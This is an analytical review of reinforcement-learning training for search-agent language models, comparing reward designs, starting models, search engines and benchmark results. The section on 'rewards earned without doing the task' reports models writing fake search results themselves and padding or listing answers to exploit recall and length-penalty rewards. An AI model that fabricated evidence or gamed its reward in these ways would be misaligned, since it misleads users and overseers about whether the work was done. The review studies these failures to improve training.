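PN and RN are the numbers of words in the predicted and reference answers, and IN is the number of words they share. If the reference is "20 June 1837" and the model answers "June 1837", F1 is 2 × 2/(2 + 3), or 0.8. The same answer in a broken format earns −1.2. A perfect answer in a broken format earns −1, less than the 0 for a completely wrong answer in the correct format.

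Song and colleagues trained two models this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they left out stage one, the Llama model answered directly without searching. The format penalty may be part of the reason. Suppose direct answers have an average F1 of 0.3 and answers after a search have 0.6, but one searching attempt in five gets the tags wrong. The average reward for searching is then 0.6 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, less than the 0.3 for answering directly, so training would discourage searching even though it doubles the F1. In this example, searching earns a higher average reward only if fewer than 15% of the searching attempts break the format.

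This is a conjecture, but a later result fits it. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) trained the same Llama model using GRPO and a reward for exact match only, with no format penalty. The model reached an average score of 0.421. Qwen2.5-7B had reached only 0.276 when trained without a search engine, so the Llama model very probably learned to search. It seems able to do so without a warm-up under at least some rewards.

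Evidence from visual reasoning suggests that a model can keep using tools after it stops earning a bonus for doing so. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per question. A model first rewarded for using its tools made about three to five, even after the bonus had ended. Rewarding any tool call led to many redundant calls, while rewarding only calls that affected the answer led to few calls of any kind.

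### Reinforcement learning against imitation, and the choice of questions

The strongest comparison method in *R1-Searcher* was ReARTeR, which explores many possible search paths for each question at test time. On the two datasets R1-Searcher had trained on, its Qwen version scored 65.4 on HotpotQA and 63.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, measured by cover exact match in percent, while ReARTeR with GPT-4o-mini scored 46.8 and 55.4. The two systems were close on the other datasets, where R1-Searcher scored 52.8 on Bamboogle and 28.2 on MuSiQue, and ReARTeR scored 49.6 and 29.6.

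Song and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation. They collected 4,768 good attempts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4,268 of which included a search, and trained their two models to copy these attempts. The Qwen model averaged 50.1 across HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle after imitation and 60.6 after reinforcement learning. The Llama model averaged 48.2 and 58.2.

One example question asks when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The model trained by imitation identified the king from memory, wrongly, as George III, then searched for the date of his death and answered 1820. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for who the last king was, found William IV, and then searched for the date of his death.

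The ten-point gap is similar in size to the one between Search-R1 and rejection sampling, and a similar caution applies. The models trained by imitation learned from fewer than 5,000 attempts by another model, while those trained by reinforcement learning had about 130,000 of their own in stage two. Generating fresh attempts is part of reinforcement learning, so the comparison is a fair test of the two procedures as people would use them, but a weaker test of whether models learn better from rewards than from examples.

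The choice of questions also mattered. Song and colleagues called a question difficult if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to use the search engine, needed more than 20 attempts to answer it correctly. When they replaced the difficult questions with ones that took 10 to 20 attempts, the average fell from 60.8 to 58.8, and the model searched less. This is what one would expect if the model learns to search mainly from questions it cannot answer otherwise, although two points is a small difference.

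Variety in the training data had a larger effect. Training on HotpotQA alone gave 54.6 and training on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone gave 43.6, compared with 60.6 for the mixture. The model trained only on 2WikiMultiHopQA earned higher rewards during training than the one trained only on HotpotQA, but it did worse even on 2WikiMultiHopQA's own test questions. It scored 47.5 on them, compared with 54.3 for the HotpotQA model and 63.6 for the model trained on the mixture. Song and colleagues suggest that it overfit because 2WikiMultiHopQA's template-based questions resemble each other.

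### Which answer reward works best

R1-Searcher's stage two could have used another measure of a right answer. Song and colleagues trained the Qwen model with each of three and tested all of them by cover exact match:

| Reward for the answer | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Cover exact match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
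| F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

R1-Searcher attributes the poor result for exact match to its strictness. But the model trained on exact match did nearly as well as the others on HotpotQA and fell behind only on the other two datasets. A generally unsuitable reward should have hurt on all three, so this looks more like a run that went wrong on particular kinds of question. The reward scales also differed, since a wrong answer earned −1 under exact match and cover exact match but 0 under F1.

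Xu and colleagues found the opposite order when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. The average exact match on the seven sets was 0.391 with an F1 reward and 0.422 with an exact-match reward. The F1-trained model was worse even by F1, at 0.471 against 0.496. It gave answers less and less often during training, since a missing answer and a wrong one both earned zero. They then subtracted 0.1 from the F1 reward if an attempt contained no search and another 0.1 if it contained no answer. With these penalties, the model kept answering and its exact match rose to 0.429.

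R1-Searcher already had a much stronger safeguard of this kind, because an attempt without a tagged answer breaks the format and lowers the reward by 2. The two findings are compatible if F1 works well only when something else makes the model answer. They give little reason to prefer either F1 or exact match in general.

### Rewards earned without doing the task

Song and colleagues tightened their format rules several times as they found models collecting rewards in unintended ways. In some attempts, the model wrote the "retrieved" documents itself and put them in search-result tags without first making a search call. A correct answer earns the same answer reward whether the evidence is real or invented, so they made self-written documents a format violation. The Qwen base model, which they trained without a KL penalty, also produced occasional nonsense late in training.

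Using cover exact match as the reward led to long answers that contained the right one among irrelevant material. The scores in the table above also use cover exact match, so such answers get full credit. By exact match, the model trained on cover exact match averages 50.5 over the three sets and the model trained on F1 averages 53.0, which widens the gap a little.

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, had the same problem with a reward for recall, which does not count extra words against an answer. Their model padded its answers heavily. They added a penalty for length, and the model switched to listing candidate answers within the limit. The formula shows why it had room to do so. With RN and PN again the lengths of the reference and the prediction, the penalty was

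$$0.2 \times \min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{PN}{8 \times RN},\, 0\right),\, 4\right)$$

which stays at zero until the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. If the reference has two words, the model can list 16 words of candidates at no cost.

Wu and colleagues finally had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge whether each answer agreed with the reference. This reward beat plain recall by 34.71 points and recall with the length penalty by 19.48. The same judge scored the comparison, which gives an advantage to the model trained on its judgments. Even so, the padding and lists were real problems, and they are less effective at raising the reward when a judge reads the whole answer than when the reward is a word count.

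### ReSearch: a small reward for format and none for searching

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, did without a warm-up stage. Their reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \mathrm{F1} & \text{if F1 is not 0} \\ 0.1 & \text{if F1 is 0 and the format is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if F1 is 0 and the format is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

The prompt introduces a Wikipedia search tool that the model can call, lists the tags for reasoning, queries, results and answers, and includes an example layout. The model must put its final answer inside a LaTeX box command, where the program looks for it. If the program finds a right answer there, format mistakes elsewhere don't reduce the reward, whereas in R1-Searcher they would reduce it by 2.

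A format reward of 0.1 can affect training as much as a reward of 1 for a right answer, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all five attempts at a hard question are wrong and two of them have the correct format. The rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.049, so the two correctly formatted attempts get an advantage of +1.22 and the others get −0.82. Two right answers and three wrong ones would get the same advantages under a reward of 1 or 0. If one of the other three attempts is right, it gets +1.99, and the two correctly formatted failures get −0.37 each. The format reward therefore dominates the update on questions where every attempt fails and has little influence elsewhere. Early in training, when most attempts fail, it acts as a warm-up for the tags without a separate stage.

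Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on only about 20,000 MuSiQue questions. The number of searches per attempt grew throughout training. By exact match, the 7B instruct model scored 22.3 on MuSiQue (compared with 8.7 for the best prompting method on that set), 43.5 on HotpotQA (compared with 34.4), 47.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (compared with 27.9) and 42.4 on Bamboogle (compared with 24.8).

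The 32B models at first wrote long responses without using retrieval, perhaps because they had more stored knowledge to begin with, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They searched more after some early training. In one attempt during training, the 32B instruct model looks up a politician called Martín Ramírez Pech and gets passages about an artist called Martín Ramírez. Nobody had shown the model how to recover from a bad search, but it writes that it made a mistake in its query, adds "political party" and searches again.

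ReSearch is good evidence that Qwen2.5 models do not need a reward for searching. Its small format reward may not matter much either. In the published 3B results that Liang and colleagues collected, Search-R1 scores 0.312 from the base model and 0.336 from the instruct model, while ReSearch scores 0.319 and 0.331.

### What a format reward adds, by size of model

In May 2025 the group behind Search-R1 published a follow-up study in which Jin and colleagues tested a format reward separately. They changed the reward from exact match alone to

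$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, correct format} \\ 1 - \lambda & \text{right answer, incorrect format} \\ \lambda & \text{wrong answer, correct format} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, incorrect format} \end{cases}$$

The number λ sets how much the format counts. They tried 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the best value for each model size, which was 0.4 for the 7B models and 0.2 for the others. When λ is above 0.5, a wrong answer in the correct format earns more than a right answer in the wrong format. Larger values made the reward rise faster in training, but values that were too large lowered test scores.

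The format checker reads each attempt tag by tag. The attempt must begin with reasoning and may then search. Each search must be followed by its results and then more reasoning before another search or the answer, with no text between tagged sections. An attempt that reasons and answers without searching also passes, so the checker discourages malformed search calls but gives no extra reward for searching.

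The table shows average exact match on the seven question sets:

| Starting model | PPO, answer only | PPO, with format | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.312 | 0.382 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.350 | 0.420 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 | 0.459 | 0.462 | 0.491 |
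| 14B instruct | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.471 |

Adding a format reward lowered the score in four of the twelve comparisons, so Jin and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently improves performance is too strong. They also conclude that it helps base models especially. Under PPO, it raised the 3B base model's score by nearly nine points, barely changed the 7B base model's and lowered the 14B base model's by two. Under GRPO, it raised all three scores.

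Much of the pattern may also be noise or selection. The runs with a format reward used the best of four values of λ, while the answer-only runs had no such setting to tune. If a run collapsed, Jin and colleagues reported the last checkpoint before the collapse. The 7B base model's low answer-only score under GRPO, 0.350, could well come from a run that collapsed early, in which case the format reward mainly kept training stable for longer.

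The gain for the 3B base model is too large to dismiss in this way, and it appears under both algorithms. Under PPO it is mostly in the multi-hop sets. Bamboogle rose from 0.088 to 0.323 and MuSiQue from 0.049 to 0.150, while NQ rose only from 0.406 to 0.428. When Xu and colleagues compared algorithms without a format reward, the 3B model ended up searching once for every question, which is rarely enough for a multi-hop one. A small base model probably makes enough tag errors that a second search is risky, and the format reward removes some of that risk.

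Jin and colleagues also varied the number of training questions for the 3B base model. With one question, the model did not learn to search, and its average score under PPO was 0.143. With ten, training was unstable and the score was 0.261. With 100, the model searched reliably and scored 0.295. The score rose to 0.373 with 1,000 questions and 0.384 with 10,000. A model apparently needs few questions to learn to search, which fits R1-Searcher's warm-up with 350. It needs more to search well, though the gains shrink after the first thousand.

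### The model that training starts from

A model that already reasons well does not necessarily make a good search agent. Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1, and it scored 0.344 with PPO and 0.100 with GRPO. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 0.434 and 0.420. The GRPO score of 0.100 is well below the 0.181 that Qwen2.5-7B gets by answering directly without any training.

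The reasoning model rarely called the search engine early on, so it had few successful searches to learn from. With PPO it slowly learned to search, but with GRPO the training collapsed. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model following instructions poorly and not keeping to the search format in the prompt. These runs included a format reward, but it helped little because the model could earn it without searching. R1-Searcher's search reward targets this failure more directly, but Jin and colleagues did not include that kind of reward in their comparison.

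At 14B the reasoning model did learn to search, but it still scored lower than the general one, with 0.432 against 0.459 under PPO and 0.321 against 0.491 under GRPO. At the start, the ability to follow the format seems to matter more than the ability to reason at length.

It is less clear whether a base or an instruct model is the better starting point. Wu and colleagues used only instruct models for reinforcement learning because base models often failed to follow their instructions. Chen and colleagues got better results from instruct models on most of their tests, but Jin and colleagues, who used a format reward, got better results from base models at every size they tested.

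Larger models usually do better, but the evidence that the gains shrink with size is mixed. Jin and colleagues trained models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using GRPO and found that each increase in size improved results on Bamboogle by a smaller amount. They suggest that a search agent relies less on knowledge stored in its weights, so it benefits less from extra parameters. Average scores over seven datasets only partly support this. With a format reward and PPO, the base models' gains shrink, with scores of 0.389, 0.434 and 0.459 at 3B, 7B and 14B. With GRPO, the scores are 0.382, 0.420 and 0.491, so the gain from 7B to 14B is larger than the gain from 3B to 7B. In *ReSearch*, going from 7B to 32B raised the instruct model's exact match on Bamboogle from 42.4 to 56.8 but lowered it on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 47.6 to 44.9.

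### Newer models and familiar tags

Most of this evidence comes from the 2024 Qwen2.5 models, but the answer reward still worked when researchers repeated the training in 2026 on Alibaba's later Qwen3 models. Liang and colleagues report 0.453 for Qwen3-4B and 0.491 for Qwen3-8B with GRPO and exact match alone. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), Search-R1's method with PPO raised Qwen3-8B from 25.5% to 30.2% and Qwen3-1.7B from 11.6% to 21.1%. GRPO gave almost the same results. The smaller model gained about twice as much, probably because it had used the search engine so poorly before training.

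The format of search calls can change a model's score by several points. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with an exact-match reward and two search-call formats. One was Search-R1's pair of search tags, which the prompt introduces. The other was the Hermes format, which uses JSON records and which Qwen3-8B's developers had already trained it to use. Qwen3-8B averaged 42.40 on five test sets with Search-R1's tags and 49.49 with the Hermes format. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores were 39.60 and 45.20. The advantage was smaller or absent with some of the other training methods in the study.

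The result was reversed for the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which has had no such training. It reached 45.52 with Search-R1's simple tags, but training failed completely with the Hermes format, in all three ways that Zhao and colleagues tried to introduce it, because the model could not reliably write valid JSON. Both results make sense if what matters is the probability of a valid search call at the start of training. A familiar format gives an instruct model many working searches from the first step, while a base model needs a format simple enough to produce by chance. Comparing two reward schemes therefore reveals little about the rewards if the two used different tags.

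A cold start, a short round of imitation before reinforcement learning, can also raise that starting probability. *R1-Searcher* presented its lack of a cold start as an advantage, but its follow-up, *R1-Searcher++* (2025), added one, using the model's own correct attempts as examples. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) used 600 such attempts and found that they did not consistently improve the model's initial scores. The cold start mainly made training steadier and did not raise the final score.

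A model that can search may stop doing so during reinforcement learning, even after a cold start. In *SearchSkill* (2026), a 7B base model trained with two rounds of imitation improved at first under GRPO, but then its valid searches collapsed. The instruct version kept searching. In *Internalizing the Future* (2026), a model trained by GRPO without a cold start stopped using its search tools in the later stages and guessed the answers in a single turn. This failure differs from the Llama model's, although the final behaviour looks the same.

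*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports a further limit. Models trained by reinforcement learning, whether from scratch or after an ordinary cold start, came to use tools more, but still much less than models that had first imitated longer, more exploratory searches, and they scored lower. The comparison covers only the first 80 training steps, so the gap might narrow later. Over those steps, the answer reward improved the kind of searching the model started with but did not turn shallow searching into deep searching.

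### How much "outcome-only" leaves out

Song and colleagues call R1-Searcher "outcome-based", a term commonly used for all of these systems, but the systems' rewards differ a good deal. The table below applies them to the same four attempts. A wrong answer shares no words with the reference, and the program can still find the answer when the format is broken.

| Reward | Right, no search, correct format | Right, searched, broken format | Wrong, searched, correct format | Wrong, no search, correct format |
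|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReSearch | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Search-R1 with format reward, λ = 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R1-Searcher, stage one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R1-Searcher, stage two | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 with penalties for no search and no answer | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Only the original Search-R1 reward depends on the answer alone. ReSearch adds a format reward, but in both systems the model earns nothing extra for searching. The format reward gives no guidance on when to search or what to ask, so it seems fair to call both systems outcome-based, while noting that ReSearch also rewards correct use of tags.

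The reward in stage one of R1-Searcher does not depend on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer with a search gets the highest score, and a right answer without one gets a lower score. This teaches the model to search on every question. The small penalty that Xu and colleagues use for not searching also pushes the model toward searching, and it applies throughout training, even on questions the model can answer from memory. When a model is trained with such a reward, its searching is not evidence that it discovered the value of searching by itself. Better queries and the number of searches beyond the first can still be credited to the answer reward, since neither scheme rewards those.

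The reward is not the only thing that can help a model start searching. Every prompt in these experiments describes the search engine and its tags. Qwen3 models were also trained by their developers to call tools before any of this training begins, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this earlier training adds several points. Even when such a model is rewarded only for the final answer, its first searches can come from demonstrations in that earlier training. The older base models give clearer evidence that an answer reward can establish searching, because the prompt was their only other help.

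## Do the learned habits carry over to other questions and search engines?

A search agent's habits can carry over to question sets it did not train on, to a different search engine, or from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to the live web. Most papers report only results on new question sets. Search-R1, for example, trained on two question sets and also improved on five others. The other two kinds of transfer matter more in practice, since few users will connect a search agent to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

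### Training one model with four search engines

In a May 2025 follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model four times with PPO, changing only the search engine each time. All four engines searched the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages at a time.

| Engine | How it picks passages | Average recall | Average EM | Searching during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
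| Random | at random | 0.000 | 0.241 | soon stopped |
| BM25 | by shared words, with rare words counting more | 0.176 | 0.352 | kept increasing |
| E5, approximate | by similar meaning, with a fast search that can miss close matches | 0.261 | 0.379 | moderate |
| E5, exact | by similar meaning, comparing the query with every passage | 0.304 | 0.430 | moderate |

Recall is the share of cases in which the retrieved text contains the reference answer. These figures probably describe searches that used the original question rather than the model's own queries. On Bamboogle, exact E5 had a recall of only 0.107, but the model trained with it had an accuracy of 0.424.

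The model that received random passages soon stopped searching. Its average EM of 0.241 is not far below the 0.276 that the same base model reached in the Search-R1 experiments when trained without a search engine. Whether BM25 or approximate E5 works better depends on the questions. The BM25 model scored higher on HotpotQA (0.404 against 0.372) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.370 against 0.287), but much lower on NQ (0.341 against 0.468) and Bamboogle (0.280 against 0.400).

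All four runs started from the same weights, so the model lacked the same facts each time. If it had learned only to notice when it lacked a fact, it should have searched about equally often in every run. But the answer reward favours searching more when a search does more to raise the chance of a correct answer, and this depends on the engine as well as on the model's knowledge. Suppose the model answers a question correctly from memory 20% of the time. If it is right 50% of the time after an E5 search, 30% after a BM25 search and 15% after reading random passages, these change its chance of being right by +30, +10 and −5 percentage points. The model therefore learns how useful the engine it trains with tends to be, as well as when it lacks a fact.

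The same reasoning explains why the BM25 model searched more and more. BM25 often misses the right passage on the first query, so searching again with a reworded query may help. E5 finds the passage on the first query more often, and when it does, another search adds little.

Jin and colleagues give the example of a question about which member of the Hells Angels stabbed someone at a 1969 rock concert. The model trained with random passages did not search, placed the killing at Woodstock and answered "Manson". The BM25 model searched three times. Its last two queries were almost identical, and both returned a passage about fossil insects named after the Rolling Stones. It then answered with a made-up name. The E5 model searched once, using the question almost word for word as its query, found an article about the killing at the Altamont concert and correctly answered "Alan Passaro".

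### Changing the engine after training

A model that has adapted to one search engine during training might do badly with another. The prompt does not identify the engine, so the search results are the model's only information about it. Jin and colleagues tested the BM25 model and the two E5 models with each other's engines and with Google, which none of them had used in training.

Google searches cost money, so the test had only 512 questions: 125 from Bamboogle, 189 from SimpleQA and 198 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to look up. Each cell below gives the exact-match score on Bamboogle, then on SimpleQA.

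| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | Tested with approximate E5 | Tested with exact E5 | Tested with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.280 / 0.243 | 0.432 / 0.159 | 0.424 / 0.259 | 0.496 / 0.540 |
| E5, approximate | 0.240 / 0.270 | 0.400 / 0.169 | 0.440 / 0.254 | 0.528 / 0.603 |
| E5, exact | 0.312 / 0.249 | 0.400 / 0.196 | 0.424 / 0.265 | 0.560 / 0.603 |

The engine used in the test mattered much more than the one used in training. On SimpleQA, the three models scored about 0.26 with exact E5 and between 0.54 and 0.60 with Google. On average, that is about 60 more correct answers out of 189, far too many to be due to chance. No model had a clear advantage with the engine it was trained with. When tested with BM25, the model trained with exact E5 scored higher on Bamboogle than the model trained with BM25, but by only four questions.

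GPQA scores hardly changed, averaging 0.295 with exact E5 and 0.313 with Google. GPQA questions normally have four choices, so random guessing would score about 0.25.

It is not too surprising that the models could use Google, because every engine in the test accepts a query in ordinary words and the results always arrive as three passages between the same tags. But Google searches far more than a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The gain on SimpleQA could come from the larger collection or from better ranking, and the experiment does not separate the two.

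Jin and colleagues did not include the model trained with random passages in this test, although it is the one most likely to fail. A model moved to a worse engine than it trained with can respond to poor results by trying another query, but a model that has stopped searching receives no results, so it has no evidence that a new engine is better. This is a risk for anyone who trains with a poor engine and plans to switch to a good one later.

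Song and colleagues ran a similar test with R1-Searcher, which had trained with a local copy of Wikipedia. When they connected it to Google, its score on Bamboogle improved by 18.2%. This must be a relative gain, from 66 of 125 questions (52.8%) with the local copy to 78 with Google, because a gain of 18.2 percentage points would not give a whole number of questions. GPT-4o-mini also summarised the web pages before R1-Searcher read them, so part of the gain may come from the summaries.

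### Training on the live web

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, used the live web during training as well. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using 16 attempts at each of 256 questions per step and up to ten tool calls per attempt. A search typically returns ten results, each with a title, address and short extract. If the model asks to open any of the pages, a separate reading agent reads them in segments, notes what is relevant, decides when to stop and returns its notes. The reward is the answer's F1 score if the format is correct and −1 if it is not.

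One training step has 4,096 attempts, which may all need the web at about the same time. Search providers limit requests per second, and many websites block automated visitors. Zheng and colleagues used a cluster of 50 servers to handle the tool calls, retried failed requests, and saved search results to reuse if the same query came up again within, for example, seven days.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to remove questions that the model could answer from memory. The model attempted each question ten times without searching, and if any response contained the right answer, they discarded the question. This left 80,000 training questions, three quarters of them multi-hop. Some questions that the model could answer will have remained, since one that it gets right once in 20 attempts has a 60% chance of passing the filter. The filter also removes most of the questions on which the model could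 have learned not to search. They did not apply it to the test questions.

The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

| Test set | Search-R1 (base), local Wikipedia | R1-Searcher, Wikipedia through Bing | DeepResearcher, open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 60.0 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 |
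| MuSiQue | 27.5 | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 57.6 | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

DeepResearcher has the highest score on every set. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on the real web is "a fundamental requirement" for robust research skills, but the comparison does not show this, because the systems differ in too many other ways. DeepResearcher trained on NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, while Search-R1 trained only on NQ and HotpotQA. On the two shared sets, DeepResearcher leads by less than two points, and its F1 scores are lower. Its lead is 8.8 points on TriviaQA and 18.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which only DeepResearcher trained on.

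R1-Searcher did use the web in this test, but its queries were restricted to Wikipedia, and it received summaries of the first three results instead of choosing which pages to open. Zheng and colleagues note that some Bamboogle questions need information from outside Wikipedia, so the restriction may explain part of the 7.2-point gap (nine questions) on that benchmark. A fairer test would use the same questions to train one model on local documents and another on the web, then evaluate both with the same web tools.

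### Training with an imitation search engine

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *ZeroSearch*, though during training they replaced the search engine with a language model that writes search results, rather than with local documents. They did this to avoid the cost of paid searches and the unpredictable quality of their results.

To build this simulator, they first had a model answer questions with a real search engine and collected its queries and the documents that came back. A language model labelled each document useful if it contained enough information to answer its query, and noisy if it didn't. They then fine-tuned the simulator to write either kind of document, depending on whether its prompt contains the word "useful" or "noisy". For each query, it writes five documents of about 30 words each.

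The simulator becomes less helpful as training goes on. If t is the fraction of training completed, the probability of noisy documents is

$$P(t) = P_{\text{start}} + \left(P_{\text{end}} - P_{\text{start}}\right)\frac{4^{t} - 1}{3}$$

which rises slowly at first and faster towards the end. If the probability goes from 0 to 0.5, it is about 0.07 a quarter of the way through training, 0.17 at the halfway point and 0.30 at three quarters. The model can therefore learn to search while the results are mostly good, and deal with bad ones later.

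The simulator's prompt also contains the question and its correct answer. This helps a simulator that does not know the fact, but a badly chosen query can then bring back the right answer. For the question about where the Lost Gravity roller coaster was made, the simulator could mention Germany after the first search, and the model would not need to look for the manufacturer. Training could then teach the model less about writing good queries.

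Sun and colleagues compared models trained with the simulator to models trained with Google using Search-R1's method. All the models used Google in the test. The scores are exact-match percentages averaged over the seven question sets.

| Starting model | Trained with Google | Trained with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 39.51 | 40.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 38.17 | 39.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 32.81 | 34.47 |
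| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 28.13 | 31.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 34.21 | 36.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruct | 30.48 | 30.98 |

The models trained with the simulator did better than those trained with Google in all six comparisons, but most of the gaps are under two points. For the 7B base model, all of the gain is on single-hop questions, and the multi-hop average is 29.3 with either kind of training. For the 3B base model, nearly all of the gain is on multi-hop questions. This looks more like noise than a particular advantage of the simulator, so the safer conclusion is that the two kinds of training worked about equally well.

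Weaker simulators also worked, though less well. The Qwen2.5-3B base model scored 8.82 before training, and 30.47 after training with a fine-tuned 3B simulator, 33.53 with a 7B one and 34.47 with the 14B one used in the main comparison. Gradually raising the probability of noisy documents gave 34.47, compared with 32.59 when it stayed at 0.5. The model still learned a good deal at that constant level, unlike the model that Jin and colleagues trained with random passages, presumably because half of the results were useful.

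These results count against the claim that models must be trained on the live web. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes the real web's noise and instability as the main bottleneck in training and uses an isolated imitation of the web instead. For short factual questions, it seems to be enough that the search results during training are often informative and have a similar form to those the model will see later.

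### How new the test questions are

The question sets used to test a model on unseen questions resemble the ones it trained on. In both, most questions ask for facts in Wikipedia, and the answer is usually a name, a date or a place. Researchers usually call a good score on the unseen sets generalisation, but it does not show that the model can search for other kinds of information.

Models can also answer many of the questions without searching. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, tested two models without retrieval on 3,869 questions from five of the usual question sets. A DeepSeek model got 36.65% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%. They had already removed 256 questions that their system's planning model had answered without searching, 182 of them from PopQA.

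With a search engine, Qwen3-32B scored 31.38% on the same questions, a gain of almost 13 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.24% with search. It was probably the same DeepSeek model as in the memory test, and if so, searching added only 0.6 points of exact match and about three points of F1. Exact match on these questions is a poor measure of how well such a model searches.

Cai and colleagues interpret DeepSeek's high score as a sign of benchmark contamination, meaning that the test material was in the model's training data. But the answers are in Wikipedia, so the model could have learned them during pre-training without seeing the test questions. In either case, a correct answer is weak evidence of a successful search.

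Memory can also affect training. Zhao and colleagues checked the 2018 Wikipedia copy for the documents that HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue list as evidence, and found that 295,331 were missing, so 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions lacked some necessary evidence. A model trained with Search-R1's method still answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once.

For 831 of the 1,697 questions, every attempt was right, so the model learned nothing from them. The other 866 had both right and wrong attempts, so they changed the weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many of the rewards for these questions came from correct guesses rather than successful searches. Some of the answers may have been in other passages, so probably at most 866 questions were affected this way.

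When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and trained again, average exact match rose by 2 to 6 points, depending on the training method, which was more than the difference between the methods. When they trained only on questions answerable from both versions of Wikipedia, the gap between the versions shrank to about one point or less. Gaps in the document collection can also change which method appears best. Search-R1's method ranked first of four with the completed collection and third with the original one.

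### False and misleading sources

A copy of Wikipedia may lack a page, but it contains relatively little text written to mislead. *SOAR* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the correct evidence with misleading information in 5% of the training samples. The questions chosen for these samples were on obscure subjects, and the model could already answer them from memory.

The scores of Search-R1 and IKEA, another trained search agent, fell by an average of 0.038. Search-R1's fabrication rate rose from 16.08% to 18.23%. *SOAR* attributes this to the models learning to distrust outside sources, which fits the finding that a model learns how useful its search engine is. The choice of questions probably made the effect stronger, because answering them from memory succeeded and using the search results failed. With the training method that *SOAR* proposes, scores fell half as much, by 0.019.

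*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) studied bad sources at test time by giving 12 systems, including Search-R1, an artificial search engine with controllable faults. For each query, a language model wrote one document, which could be true or false, relevant or irrelevant, and apparently from a reliable or an unreliable website. Each test made one of these properties good in all, half or none of the documents and kept the other two good throughout. The systems answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of much harder web questions.

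Several open-weight systems answered confidently even when the sources showed obvious signs of being unreliable. On HotpotQA, systems also answered many questions from memory when every document was factually wrong. Answering from memory protects the score from bad sources, but it is further evidence that systems can answer HotpotQA questions correctly without searching. Some of the false documents may have been unconvincing, or not even clearly false. Three people checked a sample of 50 documents, and their judgments matched the intended label 85.5% of the time for factuality and 96.4% for trustworthiness.

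The usual answer reward does not teach a model to be cautious in such cases. Declining to answer earns zero, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, so guessing is always at least as good. Zheng and colleagues give an example of DeepResearcher declining to answer after failing to find what it needed, but its training did not reward this.

Rousseau and colleagues use a test score that gives credit for declining to answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of documents that are trustworthy, relevant and factually correct. If half the documents are false but all are trustworthy and relevant, ρ is 0.5 and declining earns 0.5, so answering is the better choice only when the model has more than an even chance of being right. Search-R1's training did not use such a score, so its lack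 of caution by this measure may reflect its reward more than any limit on what the model could learn.

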